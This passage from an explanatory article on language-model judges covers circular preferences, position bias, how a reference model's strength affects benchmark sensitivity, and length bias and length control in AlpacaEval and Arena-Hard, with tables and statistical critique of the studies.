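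Mistral Small 3.1, the judge with the most cycles, shows a different pattern, with its cycles concentrated in a few documents. If its 4.1% rate were spread randomly, about 90% of documents would have at least one cycle, but only half did. In the document with the most cycles, 17 of the 56 groups formed one, out of a maximum of 20 possible with eight summaries. Gupta and Kumar suggest that such documents typically have summaries that differ only subtly in quality.

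### Position bias as a cause

Xu and colleagues call a prompt consistent if the judge picks the same winner in both answer orders for all three pairs of models. For the three closest models, GPT-4 Turbo was consistent on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of these was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the order of the answers changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts.

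The paper treats conflicts on consistent prompts as evidence that position bias is not the only cause and that the judge's own criteria sometimes produce circular preferences. But for the three closest models, this evidence comes from a single prompt. The link between order effects and conflicts also doesn't prove that position bias causes most conflicts, because a judge is more likely both to be swayed by order and to contradict itself when two answers are nearly equal.

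Compared with picking one order at random, averaging both orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17 to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger judge, with the smallest reduction for the three closest models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it slightly increased them, because so many of its averages became ties.

### Chain-of-thought, checklists and ties

Xu and colleagues also tried six ways of prompting GPT-4 Turbo to judge the three closest models. Some prompts had the judge write out its reasons before the verdict (chain-of-thought reasoning). Others supplied a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 Turbo had generated for the task.

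| Prompt | Consistent prompts | Non-transitive cases | Without the tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Chain-of-thought | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Chain-of-thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Chain-of-thought, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Chain-of-thought, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

The checklist made almost no difference to a judge that gave only a verdict. Chain-of-thought more than doubled the number of non-transitive cases, even though it made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. Adding the checklist to chain-of-thought raised the number further, to 177. Xu and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning leads the judge to apply its own criteria, which may conflict with those on the checklist.

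Loss of detail may explain why chain-of-thought raised the count even without a checklist. A judge that has just argued for one answer will usually put nearly all its probability on that answer. If the two orders produce opposite verdicts, the average is close to 50% and counts as a tie. A judge that answers at once might give A 90% in one order and 30% in the other, which averages to 60%, a clear preference for A. Without the tie rule, tiny differences decide the near-ties, which could also produce extra cycles.

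Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing the judge to declare ties makes the problem worse. For chain-of-thought without a checklist, that depends on the counting method. Allowing ties raised the number of cases from 47 to 92 when counted without the tie rule, but lowered it from 153 to 144 when counted with the rule.

### What newer studies add

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that most violations of transitivity come from ties, and proposed a way to break those ties. A common procedure runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge instead adds up each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge's probabilities are 55% for A, 35% for B and 10% for a tie in one order, and 30%, 62% and 8% in the other. The common procedure records a tie because A and B each won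 once. TrustJudge picks B, whose total of 97 is higher than A's 85.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions from Arena-Hard and an older benchmark, MT-Bench. They count a set of four answers if any three of them conflict. Each set contains four groups of three, so their rates are higher than if they had counted each group separately.

| Judge | Common procedure | TrustJudge |
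|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.6% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Removing ties necessarily removes the conflicts they create, so the lower rates don't by themselves mean the verdicts are better. Agreement with human-checked verdicts also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o. But when the human-checked verdict has a winner, every tie counts as wrong, so a method that produces fewer ties has an advantage on this measure.

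The DeepSeek model in the table was trained to reason at length, and its judgments conflicted with one another more than twice as often as those of Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. Results from one small model are weak evidence about large reasoning models. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't carry over to the frontier models of late 2026.

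Judging one quality at a time is another proposed remedy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that splitting a verdict into separate criteria reduces cycles without eliminating them. Results from *TrustJudge* suggest that this doesn't always help. When Llama 3.1 70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately under the common procedure, an average of 44.7% of the sets of four contained a conflict, compared with 7.2% for overall verdicts. The two experiments used different sets of questions and answers, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference.

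### A judge without cycles can still be unreliable

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other within one run from whether a second run gives the same ranking. A judge that followed a new random order in each run would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless. A judge could also repeat the same contradictions in every run and so produce the same ranking each time.

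They measure the first property with Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the number of groups of three that form a cycle and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. It is 1 when there are no cycles. For the second property they use Kendall's tau between the rankings from two runs.

Three small open models (Llama, Qwen and a DeepSeek model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) ranked people by urgency on four datasets, three covering people in need of housing and one covering emergency-room patients. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, and Qwen had the most on three. Yet Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, and Llama's were the least repeatable on two. Choosing the judge with the fewest cycles would therefore have meant choosing less repeatable rankings. Ranking people by urgency is very different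 from comparing chatbot answers, but the distinction between cycles and repeatability applies to both.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cycles stayed about the same as the number of people ranked grew, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulation it fell towards zero, because nearly all the cycles involved close neighbours. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two datasets grew in different ways. They drew the smaller sets of people at random from the full dataset, and a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the whole, whatever the judge. The simulation added new items at the ends of the scale, so a growing share of the groups checked for cycles contained items far apart and easy to order.

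Cycles can also arise when a judge applies different standards on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a language model making repeated pairwise choices over a fixed set of items. The combined choices contained cycles, but a mixture of several individually consistent orderings could account for them. This is Condorcet's problem again, with repeated calls to one judge in place of different prompts. Averaging over more calls will not remove such a cycle, because the averaged preferences are themselves cyclic.

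### Cycles in human preferences

Replacing the language model with human judges would not guarantee transitivity. If three people each rank three answers at random, there are 216 possible combinations, and 12 of them produce a majority cycle. That is a chance of 1 in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the same figure to bound the chance of a cycle among a larger number of answers. With $n$ answers, it is at least

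$$1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor},$$

which comes to 44% for 30 answers. This is a calculation about random preferences, and people who largely agree about which answers are good would produce fewer cycles. It doesn't reveal how often real raters' combined verdicts on chatbot answers form one.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may also be non-transitive. Their test scores each ranking method by how closely it matches the human votes on Chatbot Arena, but if those votes contain cycles, no single ranking can reproduce them all.

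## What happens when the reference model is much weaker or stronger than the models compared?

Even a judge that never contradicts itself can fail to separate two alignment methods if the reference model is much weaker or stronger than both. When both methods beat the reference on nearly every prompt, their win rates are both just below 100%, and when the reference almost always wins, they are both just above 0%. Researchers call this effect saturation.

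### What a lopsided reference costs

Suppose a judge follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same scores on every prompt, and its verdicts on methods A and B are independent. A beats the reference R with probability $p_A$ and B beats it with probability $p_B$. On an informative prompt, where only one of them beats the reference, the odds that the winner is A are

$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)} = \frac{e^{s_A-s_R}}{e^{s_B-s_R}} = e^{s_A-s_B}.$$

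The reference's score cancels, which leaves A's odds of beating B directly. A prompt is informative when exactly one of the two methods beats the reference, and each informative prompt provides exactly as much information as one head-to-head comparison. The strength of the reference only determines how many prompts are informative. If the methods are close and each beats the reference with probability of about $p$, the share of informative prompts is $2p(1-p)$.

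The evidence per prompt is thus proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Even then, only half the prompts are informative, so comparing two models through a reference takes at least twice as many prompts as comparing them head-to-head. At $p = 0.9$, only 18% of prompts are informative, and the comparison through a reference takes about 5.6 times as many prompts.

The table applies this to two methods, one of which (A) would win 55% of their direct comparisons. The head-to-head test needs 617 comparisons, according to the power calculation that Don-Yehiya and colleagues apply to informative prompts.

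| Both methods' win rate against the reference | Informative prompts | Prompts needed | Multiple of a head-to-head test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference (head-to-head) | 100% | 617 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,234 | 2 |
| 70% or 30% | 42% | 1,469 | 2.4 |
| 80% or 20% | 32% | 1,928 | 3.1 |
| 90% or 10% | 18% | 3,428 | 5.6 |
| 95% or 5% | 9.5% | 6,495 | 10.5 |

Counting judgments instead of prompts doubles the difference, because each prompt needs one judgment in a head-to-head comparison and two in a comparison through a reference. A team that ranks many methods saves some of those extra judgments, since it can reuse each method's run against the reference in every comparison.

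The problem is hard to see from the scores alone. In this example, A leads by about 5 points when the reference is evenly matched and by 1.8 points when both methods beat the reference 90% of the time. On 805 prompts, the standard error of each win rate also falls from 1.8 points to 1.1, so each score looks more precise even though the lead has shrunk by a larger proportion than the error.

An overall win rate near 50% doesn't guarantee that the reference separates the methods well, because variation in win rates across prompts reduces the share of prompts that are informative. For example, if both methods beat the reference 90% of the time on half the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, each has an overall win rate of 50%, but only 18% of the prompts are informative.

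The two methods also answer the same prompts and face the same reference answers, so their overall win rates are not independent. A bad reference answer, for example, lets both win. Researchers can account for this by comparing the methods prompt by prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends this paired analysis from two models to any number, using a single statistical model with a random effect for each question.

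### AlpacaEval's change of reference

Top scores on AlpacaEval's first version saturated within months of its release. On the short leaderboard in AlpacaEval's documentation, GPT-4 scores 95.3%, Claude 88.4%, and ChatGPT 86.1%. GPT-4's standard error is 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for Guanaco-65B, which scores 71.8%.

In September 2023, the team behind Xwin-LM, a family of open models built on Llama 2, announced that its 70-billion-parameter model had overtaken GPT-4 on the benchmark. The model scored 95.57% and GPT-4 scored 95.28%, a difference of about two prompts out of 805. When the team used GPT-4 as the reference, the model's win rate was 60.61%.

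No one could have predicted that result from the first pair of scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model with independent verdicts, those scores are compatible with any head-to-head win rate from about 40% to 63% (a 95% interval). The announcement was right about the order, but the evidence for it came from the direct comparison.

AlpacaEval's maintainers switched the reference model to GPT-4 Turbo in January 2024 "to make the benchmark more challenging" and to reflect the current state of the art. GPT-4's win rate fell to 23.6%, so by the $p(1-p)$ rule each prompt gave about four times as much information as before about models at GPT-4's level.

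After the change, saturation affected weaker models instead, including many of the small open models researchers use to test alignment methods. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) evaluated such models on AlpacaEval 2.0's prompts, with GPT-4o as both judge and reference. Before preference training, Mistral 7B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 6.8%. At that level, comparing two models head-to-head takes about one-eighth as many prompts as comparing their win rates against the reference.

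Tsai and colleagues also show how much the gap between models depends on the opponent. Their training procedure repeatedly generates answers, has a stronger model rate them, and trains on the best and worst. Three variants with parts of this procedure removed or restricted scored 6 to 10 points below the full version against GPT-4o, and 9 to 19 points below it against GPT-4-0613, an older model. Saturation could account for this, because the same difference in Bradley-Terry score produces a gap of 2.5 points when the models win about 15% of comparisons and nearly 5 points when they win half. But each variant was trained only once, and GPT-4o may judge differently when one of the answers is its own.

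Saturation is a problem mainly when the models compared are similar. In AlpacaEval's analysis of its first version, 150 prompts were enough for a paired test to separate 74 of the 78 pairs of models on the short leaderboard. Those models ranged from GPT-4 down to systems that lost to text-davinci-003 most of the time. Two DPO variants trained from the same SFT checkpoint are usually much more similar than these.

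### Twenty-two models as the reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect with their round robin of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, judged by five open language models (866,250 judgments in all). Because a round robin contains every possible single-reference evaluation, they could treat each model in turn as the reference and compare the resulting ranking with the full round-robin ranking.

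With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was highest when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, at 0.957, with 5 of the 231 model pairs changing order. It was lowest when the reference was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, at 0.818, with 21 pairs changing order. The average was 0.901, or about 11 pairs.

These values form an inverted U when plotted against the reference's rank, with the best references in the middle and the worst at the ends. At the strong end, o3 gave the lowest agreement with the round robin for all five judges.

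Results for weak references are less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, the paper's example of a weak reference, had the second-lowest tau with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge (0.827) and tied for second-lowest with each of the two Qwen judges. With GPT-OSS 120B and GPT-OSS 20B, it reached 0.922 and 0.905, both above the average for all references. The judges rank the models differently, so Maverick may not have been near the bottom for those two. Rank also doesn't fully explain tau for references between the extremes. Qwen3 235B, for example, had a tau of only 0.844 with DeepSeek-V3.

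A repeat on AlpacaEval's prompts gave a clearer penalty for weakness. It used 11 older models, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reference | Tau with the round robin | Pairs in a different order (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B | 0.964 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.927 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Yi 34B, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.891 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Guanaco 65B, GPT-4o | 0.818 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Preview) | 0.782 | 6 |
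| Falcon 40B | 0.600 | 11 |

The difference between the two experiments fits the $p(1-p)$ rule. Falcon 40B dates from 2023 and was compared with models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of its opponents must have beaten it almost every time. The 22 models on Arena-Hard were all fairly recent, and even the weakest could win some comparisons. The reference's distance in strength from the models being compared matters more than its rank, which reflects that distance only roughly.

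The entry "GPT-4 Turbo (Preview)" is probably AlpacaEval 2.0's default reference. AlpacaEval's files label the reference answers "gpt4_1106_preview", after the preview OpenAI released in November 2023. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't say whether they used that preview or the one OpenAI released in January 2024. If they used the November preview, the benchmark's default was the second-worst choice among these 11.

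### How many prompts are informative?

To explain the inverted U, Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a reference's *informativeness* as the share of cases in which two models receive different verdicts against it, averaged over all prompts and all pairs of models:

$$I(R) = \frac{1}{N\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{x}\ \sum_{a<b} \mathbf{1}\big[v_a(x) \ne v_b(x)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $n$ is the number of models compared with the reference, and $v_a(x)$ is the verdict from comparing model $a$ with the reference on prompt $x$.

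If every verdict is a win or a loss, informativeness cannot go far above 50%. Suppose $k$ of the $n$ models beat the reference on a prompt. A pair is informative only if one model wins and the other loses, so $k(n-k)$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs are informative. This number is largest when about half the models win. With 21 models, the maximum is 110 of 210 pairs, or 52.4%, and it approaches 50% as the number of models grows. The paper derives the 50% limit by assuming transitivity, but the counting argument holds for any judge that never declares a tie.

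The measured values range from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini and average 57%. Most exceed the limit because the Arena-Hard judge has five possible verdicts, and a slight loss counts as different from a clear one.

This way of counting overstates how informative o3 is as a reference. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe as wasting two-thirds of the budget. If only wins counted, those 500 prompts could not separate any two models, and o3's informativeness could be at most about 17%. The rest of its 45.5% comes from distinctions among models that failed to beat it, such as between a slight loss and a clear one, which a ranking by plain win rates ignores.

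Dividing the number of informative prompts a test needs by the reference's informativeness gives the total:

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 is too small to reliably detect a 55% edge but more than large enough to detect a 60% edge with any of the 22 references. By the same calculation, the smallest edge its 750 prompts can reliably detect is about 55.8% with o3 Mini and 56.7% with o3. The worst reference therefore reduces sensitivity by less than one percentage point on the paper's own measure. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the strength of each verdict, would need 930 prompts to detect a small edge with a reference of average informativeness, compared with 1,143 for the simpler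 test.

### Agreement with human votes

The round robin is not a neutral standard for judging references, because it pools results against all 22 models, and a mid-ranked reference resembles that pool more than one ranked near the top or bottom. If the true order of the models depends on which opponent they face, that resemblance alone could produce an inverted U, even with unlimited prompts.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also compared each ranking with the models' Chatbot Arena scores, which come from human votes. The table gives Kendall's tau for the best of the 22 references, for o3, for the average reference and for the round robin.

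| Judge | Best reference | o3 | Average reference | Round robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.581 | 0.324 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.590 | 0.305 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.495 | 0.200 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.505 | 0.295 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.419 | 0.257 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

Again, o3 was the worst reference for every judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on o3 put about 34% of model pairs in the opposite order from the human ranking, compared with 21% for the best reference, Qwen3 32B.

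The round robin did little better than the average single reference. Its advantage was at most 0.015, and with Qwen3 8B as the judge it did slightly worse. With DeepSeek-V3, six single references agreed with the human ranking better than the full round robin did, but this doesn't show that those six are better references. The best of 22 noisy results will usually look good by luck, and nobody could have picked it in advance without the human ranking.

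Which references look good also depends on the standard. Qwen3 235B was among the worst references for DeepSeek-V3 when compared with the round robin, but the second best when compared with the human ranking. The human ranking is an imperfect standard here, because visitors to Chatbot Arena ask about anything they like, while two-thirds of the Arena-Hard prompts are hard coding and mathematics problems. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the prompts rather than the judge or the reference.

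The figures for individual references come from the paper's full lists, one for each judge. The paper's summary of the five judges gives different extremes. For DeepSeek-V3, agreement with humans ranges from 0.371 to 0.562 in the summary, and the best agreement with the round robin is 0.983, which no reference reaches in the full list. The round robin's own agreement with humans appears only in the summary, so its five figures, one per judge, are less certain than the others.

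Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. The round robin's agreement with humans differs by 0.181 between the best and worst judges (the paper's text misprints this as 1.81). Between the best and worst of the 22 references, agreement differs by 0.162 to 0.295, depending on the judge. But there are only five judges, and a larger group tends to have a wider range. Removing one reference, o3, also reduces the difference between the best and worst references to between 0.133 and 0.200.

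In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues used each of 18 models as the reference and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. They found no inverted U, but for most of the stronger judges, agreement with Arena fell as the reference got better. A fairly strong reference could still work well. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on Arena-Hard prompts, using GPT-4-0314 as the only reference gave a tau of 0.817, compared with 0.843 for the full round robin, so it agreed with Arena on two fewer of the 153 model pairs. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the single reference agreed with Arena on one more pair than the round robin did.

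### Too little information, or a different order?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the failure of extreme references to a lack of information. If they are right, the true order of the models is much the same against every reference, and an extreme reference only makes the estimate noisier. Xu and colleagues attribute the dependence on the reference to inconsistent judging. If so, using more prompts would not remove it. A third possibility is that the judge is consistent but each reference gives more weight to different prompts, which can change the order of models that do well on different prompts.

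The main evidence for the first account is that informative references agree better with the round robin. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness explains 59% of the variation in tau across the 22 references. Nearly all of this comes from the five least informative references. Among the other 17, which all have informativeness above 56%, it explains about 6%. Low informativeness is a warning sign, but above a certain level, higher informativeness does not predict a better ranking.

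Noise alone also doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. Sampling error is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of informative prompts, so a drop in their share from the average of 57% to o3's 45.5% increases the error by about 12%. If the number of misplaced pairs grows roughly in proportion, it should rise from 11 to 13, but o3 had 21.

If noise is the cause, adding prompts should help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts and found that the average reference's agreement with humans rose with the number of prompts, reaching the round robin's level at about 600. By their measure, 750 prompts with o3 as the reference give about as many informative verdicts as 600 with an average reference, so o3 should nearly have reached the round robin's level, but it stayed far below.

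Both arguments accept the informativeness figures as reported. But the rankings use only wins, ties and losses, and the paper doesn't report informativeness counted that way. The share of informative prompts for o3 may then be far below 45.5%, and noise could explain much more of its poor result.

Circular preferences are an unlikely explanation for o3's result. Xu and colleagues found that these conflicts are most common among models of similar quality, so a reference far above the rest should be involved in fewer of them than one in the middle. Yet the middle references gave the best rankings. Milder violations of strong transitivity, which create no cycles, could still explain the result.

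Prompts that differ from one another fit the pattern better. If o3 is the reference and beats every model on 500 of 750 prompts, the ranking depends mostly on the other 250, where at least one model beat it. Comparing against o3 therefore favors models that are occasionally excellent, while a round robin, which includes many weaker opponents, favors models that are consistently good.

Noise cannot explain at least one case in which changing the reference model reversed the order of two models. In Xwin-LM's published results, ChatGPT scored 89.4% against text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 81.1%, but against GPT-4, ChatGPT scored 16.6% and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 30.9%. Each gap is more than four standard errors wide. Llama 2 13B Chat also won 64.2% of its direct comparisons with ChatGPT, so the weak reference gave the wrong order for this pair. We can't tell from these figures whether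 the judge was inconsistent or gave weight to different qualities depending on the opponent.

A few analyses would separate the explanations, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues have released the judgments needed for most of them:

- Rank the models with o3 as the reference on two separate halves of the prompts. If noise is the problem, the two rankings will disagree with each other about as much as sampling error predicts. If they agree with each other much better than either agrees with the round robin on the same prompts, o3 measures a different order.

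- Repeat the comparison of references separately for coding, mathematics and creative writing. If differences between these kinds of prompt cause the changes in order, most of the changes should disappear within each kind.

- Judge the same answers many times and test for violations of strong transitivity on single prompts. This would need new judgments, but it is the most direct test of an inconsistent judge, because neither a small sample of prompts nor a mixture of prompt types can affect the result.

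*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* provides a statistical method for the last test. It estimates how large violations of strong transitivity would be if sampling noise were their only cause, then compares that estimate with the observed violations. When gpt-oss-20b, which is also one of the five judges in the Arena-Hard experiment, chose between outcomes in moral dilemmas, the observed violations were significantly larger than the estimate. The model may be more consistent when it compares answers to a prompt.

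## Does the reference model's length or style favour some methods?

A judge that favours long answers responds to the difference in length between the two answers it compares. An answer of 1,500 characters looks thorough beside one of 800 and thin beside one of 2,500. The length of the reference model's answers therefore determines whether the bias helps or hurts the answer being evaluated. The same applies to headings, lists and other features of style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that language-model judges give style priority over factual accuracy and safety.

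When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge chose the longer one 68% of the time, and crowd workers chose it 64% of the time. Dubois and colleagues tested how much length could change a score on AlpacaEval 2.0 by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers. Its win rate rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise. Some of that drop may be fair, because a short answer can leave out something useful.

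A length bonus that levels off as the difference in length grows can make the ranking depend on the reference, while a fixed bonus need not. Dubois and colleagues assume a bonus that levels off and model it with tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1.

Suppose method A's answers are 1,400 characters long and method B's are 2,000, and that at equal length A is better by 0.4 in log-odds (the scale of Bradley-Terry scores). Let each method's length bonus be tanh of its answer length minus the reference's, in thousands of characters.

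| Reference's length | A's length bonus | B's length bonus | B's advantage from length | Higher win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.19 | A |
| 1,700 | −0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 | B |
| 3,500 | −0.97 | −0.91 | 0.07 | A |

The wordier of two methods gains most when the reference's answers are between the two methods' answers in length. AlpacaEval 2.0 was close to this case. Its reference answers average 2,049 characters, compared with 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus and 1,365 for GPT-4. Of the 20 models that Dubois and colleagues list, only three wrote longer answers than the reference, and all three were open models with preference training.

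GPT-4-0314, the reference model in Arena-Hard v0.1, wrote shorter answers on average than every model that scored above it. On the November 2024 leaderboard in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* (2023), it averaged 423 tokens per answer, while the 25 higher-scoring models each averaged at least 541.

### How length control works

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

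$$P(m \text{ beats } b \text{ on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

- The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the reference.
- The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length sways the verdicts on this pair of models.
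- The instruction term allows for prompts that are unusually hard or easy. Each prompt has a difficulty $\gamma_x$, and $\psi$ measures how much difficulty affects each model.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then keep those values fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores. To get the controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 prompts.

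The table gives the lowest and highest scores of five models across three kinds of instruction (concise, standard and detailed).

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9–64.3% | 41.9–51.6% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 9.4–23.2% | 21.6–33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2–24.4% | 18.2–30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7–24.6% | 23.0–23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4–12.8% | 15.8–22.0% |

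Length control works very well for Mixtral and GPT-4 Turbo. In percentage points, the range hardly narrows for GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 and widens slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although on the log-odds scale it narrows for all five models. With standard instructions, Claude 2.1 trails GPT-4-0613 by about five points. Asking only Claude 2.1 for more detail closes that gap, even after length control.

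Across 38 models, length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### The order can still depend on the reference

Setting the length term to zero doesn't make the ranking independent of the reference. On a single prompt, the difference in log-odds between methods A and B against reference $b$ is

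$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+(\psi_A-\psi_B)\,\gamma_x.$$

The reference drops out, so A and B rank in the same order on that prompt whichever reference is used. But the win rate is an average over prompts, and $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ affect how much each prompt counts. If $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$ differ, A can lead on the easy prompts and B on the hard ones, and a new reference can reverse the overall order. The earlier example with coding and writing prompts fits this formula exactly (with $\gamma_x$ = 1 for coding and −1 for writing), so length control would not prevent its reversal.

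Dubois and colleagues predict win rates against other references. Once the coefficients are known, their formula gives a win rate for any pair of models on the leaderboard, and they chart some of these predictions. But every judgment behind the chart came from a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. The predictions assume that the judge would be consistent on each prompt if the opponent changed, so they can't be evidence that it is. Dubois and colleagues don't report checking the predictions against real judgments. Xu and colleagues later collected data suitable for such a check by having GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of 20 AlpacaEval models.

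*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, had a different purpose but offers a rough check. It added a word limit to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. For each prompt, the reference answer was the shortest of three answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and its length was the limit. A model that exceeded the limit lost automatically. Otherwise GPT-4 judged the two answers without seeing the limit.

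Llama 3 70B had a higher win rate than GPT-4o on this benchmark (38.5% against 35.7%), although GPT-4o is far ahead on the standard one. The order changes because answers over the limit lose automatically, and GPT-4o exceeded the limit on 39% of prompts, compared with 10% for Llama. The last column shows each win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4 Turbo | Against the shortest answer, within the limit |
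|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 50.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 42.9% |
| Mistral Large | 32.7% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.9% | 15.7% |

All 28 pairs of models keep their order, which is mildly reassuring. But each model's figure in the last column covers a different set of prompts, and most of these models are much further apart than two models trained from the same checkpoint with different alignment methods.

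### Answers that are always longer than the reference's

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) object in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that length control depends on a condition AlpacaEval never checks. To estimate how a model would do at the reference's length, the regression needs some of the model's answers to be near that length, a requirement statisticians call positivity. If the model's answers are always longer than the reference's, the data provide no basis for the estimate.

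When every answer is far longer than the reference's, the tanh in the formula is close to 1 on every prompt, so the length term always adds about $\phi$. The model term is also constant across prompts, so fitting the data can't separate their effects.

Someone could game the length-controlled win rate by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. With this trick, GPT-4's answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of $\phi$, which brought the controlled figure down to 12.2%. But for a model that is always long-winded, the same penalty pushes the regression to attribute more of the length bonus to quality.

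A longer reference would solve the problem for that model, because some of the model's answers would then be shorter than the reference's. The reference's length therefore determines which methods the correction works for.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in 20 ways, combining four datasets with five training objectives. One run, which used supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, made Llama's answers 1,883 characters longer on average and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. On two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known correct answers, that run tied for sixth on one and fourth on the other.

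*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports lengths that make the suspicion plausible. On AlpacaEval, Llama 3 8B Instruct averages 303 words and the reference averages 324, so an extra 1,883 characters (about 300 words) would make the model's answers nearly twice as long as the reference's. But the mismatch between second place and fourth or sixth is small. The average increase could also come from a few runaway answers, since two other runs grew by more than 10,000 characters, and most answers might then still be close to the reference's length.

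The length-controlled win rate also changes with instructions about length. The Meta and New York University team trained a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to obey word limits, and its score ranged from 23% to 29% as they varied the limit. Without a limit, this model scored 26.5% and one trained with ordinary DPO scored 26.3%, so the word limit mattered far more than the training method. A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore come from how much each one tends to write. The regression may still have removed the length bias, because a model that has to fit its answer into fewer words also changes what it includes.

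### Arena-Hard's style control

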